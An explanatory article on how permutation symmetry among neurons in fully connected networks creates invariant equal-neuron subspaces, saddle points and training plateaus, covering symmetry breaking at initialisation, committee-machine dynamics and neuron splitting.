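# Permutation symmetry and neuron collapse: how interchangeable neurons create stationary solutions in fully connected networks

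## Interchangeable neurons and the subspace where two of them are equal

In a fully connected neural network, two neurons in the same layer can swap all their weights without changing what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. Because of this symmetry, if two neurons become exactly equal, ordinary gradient training keeps them equal, and the network then works like a narrower one. Neuron collapse occurs when neurons in a layer become copies, or near copies, of one another during training.

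A fully connected network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. Two common choices for σ are tanh, which is S-shaped, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With a single hidden layer of m neurons, the whole network fits on one line:

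f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here x is the input, with an extra entry fixed at 1 so that the bias is one of the weights. The vector wᵢ contains the incoming weights of neuron i and aᵢ contains its outgoing weights, so the pair (wᵢ, aᵢ) specifies the neuron.

Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs close to known correct answers. The loss L measures the average mismatch over the training examples, and its gradient lists the slope of L with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η, from the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead, which takes less computation per step but adds noise. Theorists often study gradient flow, the smooth path the weights follow in the limit where the learning rate goes to zero.

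A stationary point is a point where the gradient of L is zero, so gradient descent does not move from it. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, are the curvatures of the loss along the corresponding eigenvectors. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the loss decreases along its eigenvector and the point is a strict saddle.

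### Swapping two neurons

Exchanging neurons 1 and 2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders the m terms in the sum for f(x), so f(x) is unchanged for every x, and so is the loss. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. It holds whenever all neurons in the layer have the same activation function. The same argument applies to each hidden layer of a deeper network, where the exchange swaps two rows of a weight matrix, their biases, and the two matching columns of the next matrix.

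A layer of m neurons can be ordered in m! ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. A minimum whose neurons all differ therefore has m! − 1 equivalent minima elsewhere in parameter space (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*).

Some activation functions add further symmetries. With tanh, flipping the signs of both w and a leaves a neuron's contribution unchanged. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* treats these sign flips and permutations as a single algebraic group. With ReLU, multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number also leaves the contribution unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this scaling rule alongside permutation symmetry. The rule complicates what counts as a copy, because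 two ReLU neurons can make the same contribution with different weights.

### Why equal neurons stay equal

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 begin a training step with the same weights, so that w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂. Take one training example and write e for the slope of its loss with respect to the network's output (a single output keeps the formulas short). The chain rule gives neuron i these slopes:

- with respect to aᵢ: e · σ(wᵢ·x)
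- with respect to wᵢ: e · aᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x

Here σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The number e depends on the whole network but is the same for every neuron. Apart from e and x, the gradients for neuron i contain only neuron i's own weights. Equal neurons therefore have equal gradients, so they receive the same update and remain equal after the step. This holds for each example, and therefore for any batch, so the randomness of SGD can't separate the pair.

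Şimşek and colleagues prove a more abstract version in two lines, and it holds for any depth and any loss. Let θ be the full list of parameters and P the operation that swaps the two neurons. Permutation symmetry means that L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ). Where the two neurons are equal, Pθ = θ, so ∇L(θ) = P∇L(θ). The gradient therefore has the same entries for both neurons.

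The equal-neuron subspace of two neurons is the set of parameters at which they have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this subspace is an invariant set of SGD, meaning that a run that starts inside it stays inside for every batch size, learning rate and sequence of batches. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) extends the result to training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector. The argument still holds because swapping two neurons doesn't change that length. Optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, also preserve equality as long as the averages for the two neurons start out equal too.

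Şimşek and colleagues call this subspace a symmetry subspace, Chen and colleagues call it a permutation invariant set, and Ziyin calls it a mirror, because swapping the two neurons acts as a reflection. If we describe the neurons by their average and half their difference, s, a swap keeps the average and changes s to −s, which is a reflection across s = 0. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) uses the same picture and notes that the reflection is exact for permutations, whereas some other invariant subspaces need only an approximate one.

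Two neurons stay equal during training if both their incoming and outgoing weights are equal. If only the incoming weights match (w₁ = w₂), the neurons respond identically to every input and could be replaced with one, but training generally separates them. The gradient with respect to wᵢ contains the outgoing weight aᵢ as a factor, so the incoming weights separate at a rate proportional to a₁ − a₂. For example, if a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the first step changes w₁ but not w₂, and the neurons no longer respond alike. Equal incoming weights are sufficient only in models that fix all outgoing weights at the same value.

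In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) study which smooth sets gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the dataset and loss. For a network with a single input and two neurons, where σ is an exponential, there are exactly three: the whole four-dimensional parameter space, the plane where a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, and the complement of that plane. The condition w₁ = w₂ alone does not define such a set. For generic networks with one hidden layer, they prove that every such set comes from a symmetry of the network. For deeper networks, they show that the symmetry-induced sets exist but leave open whether there are others.

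### Stationary points inside the subspace

An equal-neuron subspace is invariant, but training usually continues within it. At most points of the subspace the gradient is not zero, so the weights keep changing while the two neurons receive identical updates. Ziyin calls the equality of the two neurons a "stationary condition", meaning that once it holds, it continues to hold, even though every weight in the network may still be changing.

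The subspace does contain stationary points, though. To find them, it is enough to look for points where the loss has zero slope along the subspace, because the slopes leading out of it are always zero. Swapping the two neurons changes their half-difference s to −s but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is an even function of s. A smooth even function has zero slope at s = 0, so the gradient at every point in the subspace lies along the subspace.

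This is the simplest instance of a rule that Palais (1979), in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*, set out for mathematical physics, where people had long used it implicitly. To find symmetric stationary points of a symmetric function, it suffices to test symmetric variations. Palais proves the rule for symmetries that preserve distances, among others, and gives counterexamples where it fails. Zhao and colleagues give a small counterexample in their work on invariant manifolds. The model F = (θ₁ − θ₂)x does not change if (θ₁, θ₂) becomes (θ₁ + θ₂, 2θ₂). That map fixes only the points with θ₂ = 0, yet the gradient of F points off that line. The map stretches distances. Swapping two neurons only reorders coordinates, which preserves distances, so the rule holds for swaps.

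The rule can greatly reduce the number of unknowns in a search for stationary points. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, study k ReLU neurons with k inputs that learn to imitate a fixed target network. Their symmetry relabels neurons and inputs together, so the neurons at a symmetric point need not be copies of one another, but the same rule applies. For one important family of symmetric points, the search involves five unknowns for any k, while without the rule it would involve 400 for k = 20.

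The principle locates stationary points but does not determine their type. Palais's first example is x² − y², which is symmetric under y → −y. The origin is a minimum along the symmetric line y = 0 but a saddle in the full plane. Stationary points also need not be symmetric. Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, proves that the stationary points adjacent to a symmetric one generically break the symmetry.

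For neurons, the stationary points inside the subspace have a concrete meaning. Two equal neurons (w, a) together contribute 2aσ(w·x), which is what a single neuron (w, 2a) would contribute. The loss on the subspace is therefore the loss of a network with m − 1 neurons, written in slightly different coordinates. Each stationary point of the narrower network corresponds to a stationary point of the wide one at which two neurons are equal, and the reverse holds too. The path towards it can differ a little. The slopes above imply that, compared with ordinary training of the narrow network, the combined outgoing weight moves twice as fast and the incoming weights half as fast. (The two copies can also share the outgoing weight unequally and still sit at a stationary point, as happens in neuron splitting, but then they are not equal neurons and the point lies off the subspace.)

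Because the loss is even in s, the second derivatives that mix the average with the difference vanish on the subspace, and the Hessian splits into two blocks, as Ziyin shows. One block holds the curvatures along the subspace, and the other holds the curvatures in directions that move the two neurons apart while keeping their average fixed. A minimum of the narrower network is therefore a strict saddle of the wide network if the second block has a negative eigenvalue.

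### How much room the subspaces take up

Each pair of neurons in a layer has its own equal-neuron subspace, so a layer of width k has k(k−1)/2 of them, or 130,816 at width 512. For a fully connected network whose hidden layers all have width k, Chen and colleagues give the total as k(k−1)/2 times the number of hidden layers.

Setting two neurons equal means matching all their weights, so each of the many subspaces where two neurons are equal has fewer dimensions than the parameter space. The difference is the number of weights attached to one neuron. For a neuron that receives a 28 × 28-pixel image and feeds ten outputs, that is 784 + 1 + 10 = 795 dimensions. Independent random starting weights land on such a subspace with probability zero. Şimşek and colleagues note that when each unit has two or more weights, paths from one ordering of the neurons to another can go around the subspace,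 as a path in a room can go around a pole. If each unit has only one parameter, these paths must cross the subspace.

Şimşek and colleagues prove that a gradient-flow trajectory that starts with all neurons different cannot reach, in finite time, a subspace where two of them are equal. Suppose one did, at time t₀. By symmetry, swapping the two neurons along the entire trajectory gives another gradient-flow trajectory, which reaches the same point at t₀. The two trajectories differ just before t₀, when the neurons are still unequal. But solutions of a well-behaved differential equation are unique backwards in time as well as forwards, so two different trajectories cannot meet at t₀.

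The lemma, as Şimşek and colleagues state it, assumes only that the loss has a continuous gradient, but a "well-behaved" loss must meet a slightly stronger condition. The loss |w₁ − w₂|^(3/2) is symmetric and has a continuous gradient, yet gradient flow on it closes a gap of 1 between w₁ and w₂ in two thirds of a unit of time. Requiring continuous second derivatives excludes such cases. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh meet this requirement if the error measure is also smooth. ReLU networks do not, but Şimşek and colleagues leave ReLU out of their analysis of networks anyway.

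The lemma still allows gradient flow to converge to the subspace in infinite time. Şimşek and colleagues note that this can happen if a stationary point on the subspace attracts in some of the directions that lead out of it. The gap between the neurons then keeps halving but never reaches zero. In practice, a gap of one billionth hardly differs from a gap of zero, so near copies deserve as much attention as exact ones. Real training also takes finite steps, and near the subspace, one step of gradient descent with step size η turns a difference s along a direction with curvature h into (1 − ηh)s, which is exactly zero only if η equals 1/h.

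The phrase "neuron collapse" comes from Ziyin, who uses it for the case in which permutation symmetry leaves a fully connected network with duplicate neurons. When neurons in a layer line up during training, other authors write of condensation, quantization, weight clustering or alignment, and usage varies. The similar term "neural collapse" is older and much better known. It describes how, in the last layer before a classifier's output, the features of all examples of one class cluster around their class average, whereas neuron collapse concerns weights. Ziyin suspects that both arise from symmetries of the loss, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

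### An example with two weights

A loss with only two parameters shows most of this at once. Şimşek and colleagues draw a version of it, inside a logarithm that doesn't move the stationary points:

L = ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²]

The goal in this example, which is not a neural network, is to find two numbers, w₁ and w₂, with sum 3 and product 2. Swapping them changes neither the sum nor the product, so the loss stays the same. The minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), where the loss is zero. The equal-neuron subspace is the diagonal w₁ = w₂.

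The slope with respect to w₁ is (w₁ + w₂ − 3) + w₂(w₁w₂ − 2), and the slope with respect to w₂ is the same with the roles exchanged. On the diagonal, where both weights are w, each slope becomes 2w − 3 + w³ − 2w, which is w³ − 3. Both slopes are −3 at w = 0 and −2 at w = 1, so training still moves the weights at these points, but keeps them on the diagonal. The weights stop moving where w³ = 3, at w ≈ 1.442. The sum is then 2.884 instead of 3, the product is 2.080 instead of 2, and the loss is about 0.0099, the lowest possible when the two weights are equal.

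To see what kind of point this is, hold the average at w and let the weights move apart: w₁ = w + s and w₂ = w − s. The sum stays at 2w and the product becomes w² − s², so

L = ½[(2w − 3)² + (w² − 2 − s²)²]

The loss depends on s only through s², as it must by the mirror argument. At the stationary point, w² − 2 is about 0.080, so the product is slightly too large. A small nonzero s of either sign reduces the product and lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle. There are no other stationary points. Both slopes are zero at a stationary point, so their difference, (w₂ − w₁)(w₁w₂ − 2), must also be zero. Off the diagonal, this happens only when the product is 2, and the sum must then be 3.

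The curvature at the saddle is 3w², about 6.24, along the diagonal and 2 − w², about −0.080, across it. Near the saddle, gradient flow therefore approaches along the diagonal about 78 times faster than it moves away across it. If the two weights arrive with a half-difference s of 0.001, s takes roughly 58 units of time to reach 0.1, or close to 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The loss stays near 0.0099 for most of that time, so someone watching the loss curve could reasonably conclude that training had finished.

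Because each unit in this example has one parameter, the diagonal separates the two minima, and the saddle is the lowest point where a path between them can cross it. Something similar happens in real networks. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths from a minimum to the equivalent minimum with two neurons swapped. Along each path, the weights of the two neurons meet at a stationary point and then trade places. In numerical tests on a toy network and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, some of these points were saddles with a single direction of negative curvature.

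Stationary points where the two weights are equal can also be local minima. Şimşek and colleagues plot the two-weight loss with other targets, including a sum of 25 and a product of 100, for which the global minima are (20, 5) and (5, 20). On the diagonal, the condition for a stationary point becomes w³ − 98w − 25 = 0, which has three solutions, one of them at w ≈ −9.77. There the curvature is about 188 along the diagonal and 100 − w², or about 4.6, across it. Both are positive, so this point is a local minimum, with a loss of about 1,002. The product is nearly right, but both weights have the wrong sign. To reach (20, 5), both must pass through zero, and when either weight is zero the product term alone adds 5,000 to the loss. Gradient flow that starts nearby with two different weights converges to the equal pair, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

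Changing only the two target numbers thus turns an invariant line that repels training into one that attracts it, while the formula and its symmetry stay the same. A network has hundreds of difference directions, and negative curvature along just one of them is enough to make a stationary point a strict saddle. Gradient noise or weight decay can also change which way the weights drift.

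## Training that starts from identical or nearly identical neurons

If every neuron in a layer starts with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, the neurons stay equal however long training runs, and a layer of 500 neurons computes no more than a single neuron could.

### Random weights as the remedy

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the problem in a 1985 report on back-propagation, which computes the gradient by passing errors backwards through the layers. They wrote that a network whose weights all start out equal can never learn a task that needs unequal weights, because every hidden neuron gets the same error signal. They called such a start "a kind of local maximum" of the error and expected that a network would never return to it after leaving. Their remedy was to start with small random weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, their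 1986 article in *Nature*, covers the problem and the remedy in one sentence: "To break symmetry we start with small random weights."

One task in that article, detecting whether a row of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions, cannot be done with equal hidden neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden neurons on this task, drawing the starting weights at random between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned the task, and its two hidden neurons had the same incoming weights with opposite signs. Two equal neurons would have acted as one, so the output could only have risen or only have fallen as a single weighted sum of the inputs increased. But the weighted sums for the symmetric rows 000000 and 100001 have the same total as those for the asymmetric rows 100000 and 000001, so no threshold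 can separate the symmetric pair from the asymmetric pair.

The 1985 account is slightly inaccurate in two places. First, the weights within a neuron need not be equal, as long as every neuron in the layer has the same list of weights. Second, the point is a "local maximum" only along directions that separate the neurons, and only where the loss falls along them. Where the loss rises along those directions, as at one equal pair in the two-weight example, separated neurons can come back together.

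Setting every weight to zero is worse than setting them all to the same nonzero value. With tanh neurons, none of the layer's weights change during training, because the gradient for each outgoing weight has a factor of tanh(0), which is zero, and the gradient for each incoming weight has a factor of the outgoing weight, which is also zero.

### Networks that start with identical features

Random starting weights became standard practice, but how much randomness a network needs remained unclear. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) removed nearly all the randomness from the starting weights.

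The smaller experiment trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on the MNIST digits. Random incoming weights were drawn for a few neurons and copied until the layer was full. The outgoing weights were drawn independently, so training could separate the copies. After 7,500 steps of SGD, the networks that had started with fewer distinct neurons still made more errors on test images. Some results even suggested that the networks would have done better without the copies. The copying probably did harm because the copies separate in very few directions at first. With ten outputs, the first update of every copy is a mixture of the same ten vectors in a space of 784 dimensions, whereas random noise can separate the copies in any direction. In an earlier version of the study, *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), mixing 1% of independent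 random weights into each copy removed the harm completely.

The larger experiment, with a convolutional network called ConstNet, made the copies fully interchangeable. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across an image. Each filter acts as a neuron, and its output is a channel. ConstNet's design follows Wide-ResNet, a standard image classifier with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Blumenfeld and colleagues set the first layer to average the three colours of the image into identical channels. They set every convolution that a skip connection bypasses to zero, gave a single constant value to the layers that increase the number of channels, and set the final layer to zero. The skip connections carry the image past the zeroed convolutions, so the network can start training, which a plain network couldn't. But the channels of each layer, as many as 640,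 start as copies of one another, with no difference in their weights.

ConstNet reached 95.37% test accuracy from this start after 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 95.40% from ordinary random weights, and Wide-ResNet reached 95.77%.

Rounding error separated the copies. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounds every intermediate result, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. Two filters that should receive the same update then receive updates that differ in the last digits. With deterministic computation, accuracy fell to 24.79%. That run still used random batches, but they made no difference, as expected from the invariance argument. The accuracy was still better than guessing, presumably because a network with one effective channel per layer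 can learn something. In the 2019 version, the deterministic run stayed at 10%, which is chance level.

Dropout can do the same job as rounding. It switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so copies that are off at different times get different updates. Blumenfeld and colleagues compared the two on different graphics processors, in shorter runs of 200 epochs:

| Processor and number format | Rounding noise | No dropout | 0.1% dropout | 1% dropout |
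|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX-1080, 32-bit | yes | 94.09% | 94.83% | 94.80% |
| GTX-1080, 32-bit | no | 24.96% | 92.72% | 92.99% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | yes | 77.81% | 94.78% | 94.82% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | no | 24.80% | 92.69% | 92.58% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | yes | 38.61% | 94.58% | 94.62% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | no | 22.55% | 91.99% | 92.55% |

Rounding noise alone is evidently an unreliable remedy. It worked on one processor but less well on a newer one, and it mostly failed with 16-bit numbers. On some hardware, runs stayed at 10% accuracy for a random number of epochs before improving. Dropout alone left a gap of about two percentage points. Blumenfeld and colleagues trace this gap to the first convolutional layer, where the usual set-up applies no dropout and the filters stay alike. When they applied dropout to every layer, the gap closed.

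After the copies separated, the average correlation between filters in almost every layer ended up close to the value it reached from random weights. Training from identical filters took a few epochs longer, and it failed at high learning rates where training from random weights succeeded. Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude that the state with identical features is extremely unstable, and the evidence for this is strong in ConstNet.

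In a deep network, an unstable starting point is not quite enough to separate identical channels, because the small differences that trigger the instability also have to pass through the layers. In a second architecture, LeakyNet, all channels also start identical, but there are no skip connections, and each of the 13 layers is initialized either to pass every channel on separately or to replace every channel with the average of all of them. Both choices transmit the image equally well as long as the channels are identical, but averaging n channels shrinks independent perturbations by a factor of about √n and gives every channel of the next layer the same input. LeakyNet reached 94.05% accuracy with no averaging layers, 93.47% with three, 87.85% with five, 44.89% with seven, and 29.77% with all thirteen.

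### Nearly equal neurons in a committee machine

Accuracy figures show whether neurons separated but not how, which is easier to study in a model simple enough to solve. In 1995, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* derived exact equations for the soft committee machine, a network with one hidden layer in which the outgoing weights are all fixed at 1 and only the incoming weights are trained. A student network with K hidden neurons learns to imitate a fixed teacher network of the same form with M hidden neurons. The activation function is S-shaped. Each example consists of a new random input x with N independent entries and the teacher's output for x. Because the outgoing weights are all 1, two student neurons are identical whenever their incoming weights are equal.

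Write wᵢ for the weights of student neuron i and vₙ for those of teacher neuron n. The overlaps are the dot products between them:

- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ, between two student neurons (Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ)
- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ, between a student neuron and a teacher neuron
- Tₙₘ = vₙ·vₘ, between two teacher neurons, which never changes

The student's average error on new inputs depends on its weights only through these numbers. With three neurons on each side, six Q's and nine R's replace 3N weights. When N is large, the randomness of individual examples averages out, and the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations:

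dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢ yₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢ hₖ + δₖ hᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢ δₖ⟩

Time α is the number of examples divided by N. The total input to student neuron i is hᵢ = wᵢ·x, and the total input to teacher neuron n is yₙ = vₙ·x. The quantity δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by σ′(hᵢ), and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. For this activation function, the averages have closed-form expressions, so one can compute the whole course of learning without simulating any network.

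In Saad and Solla's main example, K = M = 3, η = 0.1, and the teacher's weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The student vectors start with random lengths, and their overlaps with each other and with the teacher vectors are below 10⁻¹². The student neurons are not near copies at first, because their vectors are almost perpendicular. But each student vector overlaps almost equally with every teacher vector, so training quickly makes the student neurons nearly equal.

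The student then reaches a plateau, where each of its neurons has the same overlap, 1/√15 or about 0.258, with every teacher neuron. For small learning rates, the squared length of each student vector and the overlap between any two of them both approach 0.2. At those values, the squared distance between two student vectors is 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, so the student's three vectors are identical and point along the sum of the three teacher vectors. The error on this plateau is 0.0203, which is 96% lower than the error of 0.5 for a student with all its weights at zero.

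At any finite learning rate, the student vectors are only approximately equal. Each keeps a small component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors, and these components are typically uncorrelated between neurons. They raise the error slightly and do not help distinguish the teacher neurons.

A single kind of difference ends the plateau. Saad and Solla linearised the equations around the symmetric point and found that the overlap between a student neuron and one particular teacher neuron can rise by some small amount r while its overlap with each of the other K − 1 falls by r/(K − 1). The total stays the same, so to first order the error does not change, and the loss curve stays flat while r grows. If the neurons were linear, that would be the end of it, because a student whose vectors sum to the teacher's sum would already be perfect. The S-shape of the activation function makes it worthwhile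 for each neuron to match one teacher neuron well. The difference r therefore grows exponentially, with time constant τ/η, where

τ = (π/2K) · (2K − 1)^(1/2) · (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For K = 3, τ is about 21.7, so at η = 0.1 the difference grows by a factor of e every 217 units of α. Once it is large enough, each student neuron comes to match one teacher neuron, the remaining overlaps decay, and the error falls towards zero. Which student neuron matches which teacher neuron depends on the tiny initial differences in overlap, and every assignment works equally well.

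The same plateaus occur outside this idealised setting. In *Finite-Size Effects in On-Line Learning*, Barber et al. calculated the fluctuations that arise when the number of inputs is finite, and also describe a rapid fall into a phase of nearly perfect symmetry. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* reports plateaus in simulations that use a fixed training set rather than fresh examples at each step.

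### How long the escape takes

Near a strict saddle, a small difference s between two neurons grows at a rate proportional to its own size, ds/dt = cs, where c > 0 is the size of the negative curvature if training follows gradient flow. The solution is s(t) = s₀·exp(ct). Setting s(t) = 1 and solving for the time gives

t = (1/c) · ln(1/s₀)

The time to leave the saddle depends on the starting difference only through its logarithm. Since ln 1000 is about 6.9, starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds about 6.9/c to that time, and another factor of a thousand adds the same amount.

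In Saad and Solla's example, c is η/τ, or about 0.0046, so a starting preference of 10⁻¹² gives an escape time of around 6,000 units of α. A preference that small is artificial. Independent random vectors have overlaps of roughly 1/√N, so the network would need 10²⁴ inputs. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, 1/√N is about 0.036 and the same formula gives an escape time of around 720 units. A starting preference 36 billion times larger therefore shortens the plateau only by a factor of about eight. These figures are rough because the growth is not exactly exponential at either end.

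The formula also makes ConstNet's behaviour less surprising, because the time is infinite only when the difference is exactly zero. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic produces relative errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, for which ln(1/s₀) is 16.6. This is about five times the value for a difference of 0.036, a tolerable delay if c is not too small.

A strict saddle with equal neurons delays training but does not stop it, as long as the neurons start at least slightly different and neither gradient noise nor weight decay interferes. Noise can reverse the drift and pull neurons together at a saddle, as happens in some image classifiers. The delay can be long because c can be small. Saad and Solla's τ approaches 2πK in wide networks, so escape takes longer as the student and teacher both get wider. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) studies students with more neurons than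 their teacher and also finds a plateau whose length is proportional to K and depends only logarithmically on the variance of the initial student–teacher overlaps.

In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's neurons resemble one another. This makes sense, since telling similar neurons apart reduces the error less. With natural gradient descent, they found no plateau in the limit of a low learning rate. That method rescales the gradient according to how much each weight change alters the network's output. Moving two nearly equal neurons apart hardly alters the output, so the method takes much larger steps in those directions.

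### From one saddle to the next

Saad and Solla's student leaves its plateau all at once because the teacher's neurons are equally important. When some teacher neurons matter more than others, Saad and Solla report that the student escapes in stages, learning the most relevant ones first. The loss then falls in steps, and between steps the student behaves like a network with fewer neurons than it has.

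Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a general account of such staircases. They define the number of effective neurons as the smallest number that could compute the network's current function. A network with h effective neurons approaches a saddle, where the loss stays level. It then leaves the saddle close to an invariant set with h + 1 effective neurons, follows that set to the next saddle, and repeats the process. The equal-neuron subspaces are invariant sets of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues show that some networks have others. With a homogeneous activation such as ReLU, one neuron's weights need only be a multiple of another's, and in linear networks any linear dependence among neurons is enough.

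Training can make neurons nearly identical even when they start out different. In a linear network with small random weights of size ε, the weights grow exponentially along each direction in the data, at a rate set by how strongly that direction links inputs to outputs. When the weights along the strongest direction, with rate s₁, reach order 1, those along the next strongest, with rate s₂, are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and s₂ half of s₁, that is 0.01. By then the weight vectors of all the neurons lie nearly along one line, and the network works like a single neuron. If all the directions are equally strong, the weights grow along them at the same rate, and the only plateau is the initial one.

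When the output of a unit is quadratic in its incoming weights, one unit grows much faster than the others instead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, while the other is still at 0.083. A unit takes about 1/v₀ to grow large, so a start a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times longer. The logarithmic law above fails because the saddle at zero is not strict, meaning that it has no negative curvature and the loss falls only through higher-order terms.

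Deep ReLU networks with small starting weights also begin near a saddle at zero. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the directions in which gradient descent leaves this saddle. These directions play the role that eigenvectors of the Hessian play at a strict saddle. Along the best of them, a single component dominates the weight matrices of the deeper layers, so those layers also start with fewer effective neurons than actual neurons.

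This behavior depends on the neurons starting out nearly redundant and does not require small weights. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large weights, close to an invariant set but far from any saddle. The loss dropped quickly at first, and the plateaus followed. Neurons with large, independent random weights are almost never nearly redundant, and networks that start with such weights generally show no staircase.

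The saddles that Zhang and colleagues saw during training involved neurons with zero weights, proportional weights or linear dependence. They did not see the kind that exists for every activation function, in which neurons have the same incoming weights and split one outgoing weight among them. They also expect that tanh networks generally lack these dynamics. Early training aligns the incoming weights of tanh neurons, but two neurons with aligned weights of different lengths respond differently, so alignment does not keep the network at an effective width of one. The committee machine also has S-shaped neurons, yet it does settle near states in which the neurons are identical. This is probably because its outgoing weights are fixed, which leaves the neurons no other way to differ in scale or speed.

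Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, trained two tanh neurons with learnable outgoing weights to fit 2 tanh(x), which a single neuron can reproduce exactly. They ran two million steps of full gradient descent on 100 data points, with or without added noise of standard deviation 0.2. The weights first reached a plateau in a region where the network is equivalent to a smaller one, then moved slowly through a region close to the target. They stayed at the target when the data were exact, but with noisy data they eventually left it and converged to a solution that used the second neuron to fit the noise, which lowered the training error and raised the error on new data. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario. They counted two unstable directions on the plateau and typically one near the target.

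In the noisy runs, escaping the last saddle made the network worse at its actual task. Parameters that reproduce the target exactly are only loosely called saddles here, because Maleknia and Sato prove that they are almost never stationary once the data contain noise. The stationary points must lie nearby, presumably where the two neurons together give the best one-neuron fit to the noisy data. They also prove that, with enough data and little enough noise, the global minimum is very likely unique up to symmetries such as swapping neurons. Other local minima could still exist, so the claim that almost every start ends in the overfitted solution rests on their experiments.

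## Copying a neuron of a trained network

Neuron splitting replaces one neuron of a trained network with two copies and divides its outgoing weight between them. This makes the network wider without changing its output. If the original neuron has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the copies are (w, λa) and (w, (1 − λ)a). Together they contribute λaσ(w·x) + (1 − λ)aσ(w·x) = aσ(w·x), the same as the original neuron. The splitting coefficients λ and 1 − λ must sum to 1 but need not lie between 0 and 1, so 1.5 and −0.5 are also valid.

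Fukumizu and Amari (2000), in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons*, found that if the narrow network is at a stationary point, the wider network is too, for every λ. Each stationary point of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of stationary points in the wider one. The loss is constant along this line, but some segments can consist of local minima and others of saddles.

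### Why every split gives a stationary point

Let eₖ be the network's output on training example k minus the target yₖ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, L = ½ Σ eₖ². At a stationary point of the narrow network, the slopes for the neuron (w, a) are zero:

- with respect to a: Σ eₖ σ(w·xₖ) = 0
- with respect to w: a Σ eₖ σ′(w·xₖ) xₖ = 0

Splitting the neuron does not change the network's output, so every eₖ stays the same. The slope with respect to each copy's outgoing weight is still Σ eₖ σ(w·xₖ), which is zero. The slope with respect to the incoming weights of a copy with share λ is λ times the original slope, so it is also zero. The slopes for all other neurons are unchanged. The split network is therefore stationary for any λ.

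Conversely, splitting a neuron at a point that is not stationary never produces a stationary point, as Ding, Li and Sun (2026) show in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The shares sum to 1, so at least one is nonzero, and dividing that copy's slope by its share gives the original slope.

The argument works for any hidden layer of a deep network, as Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*. The layers above the copies receive the same inputs as before. Each copy sends the layers below an error signal proportional to its share of the original neuron's outgoing weights, and these signals add up to the original one.

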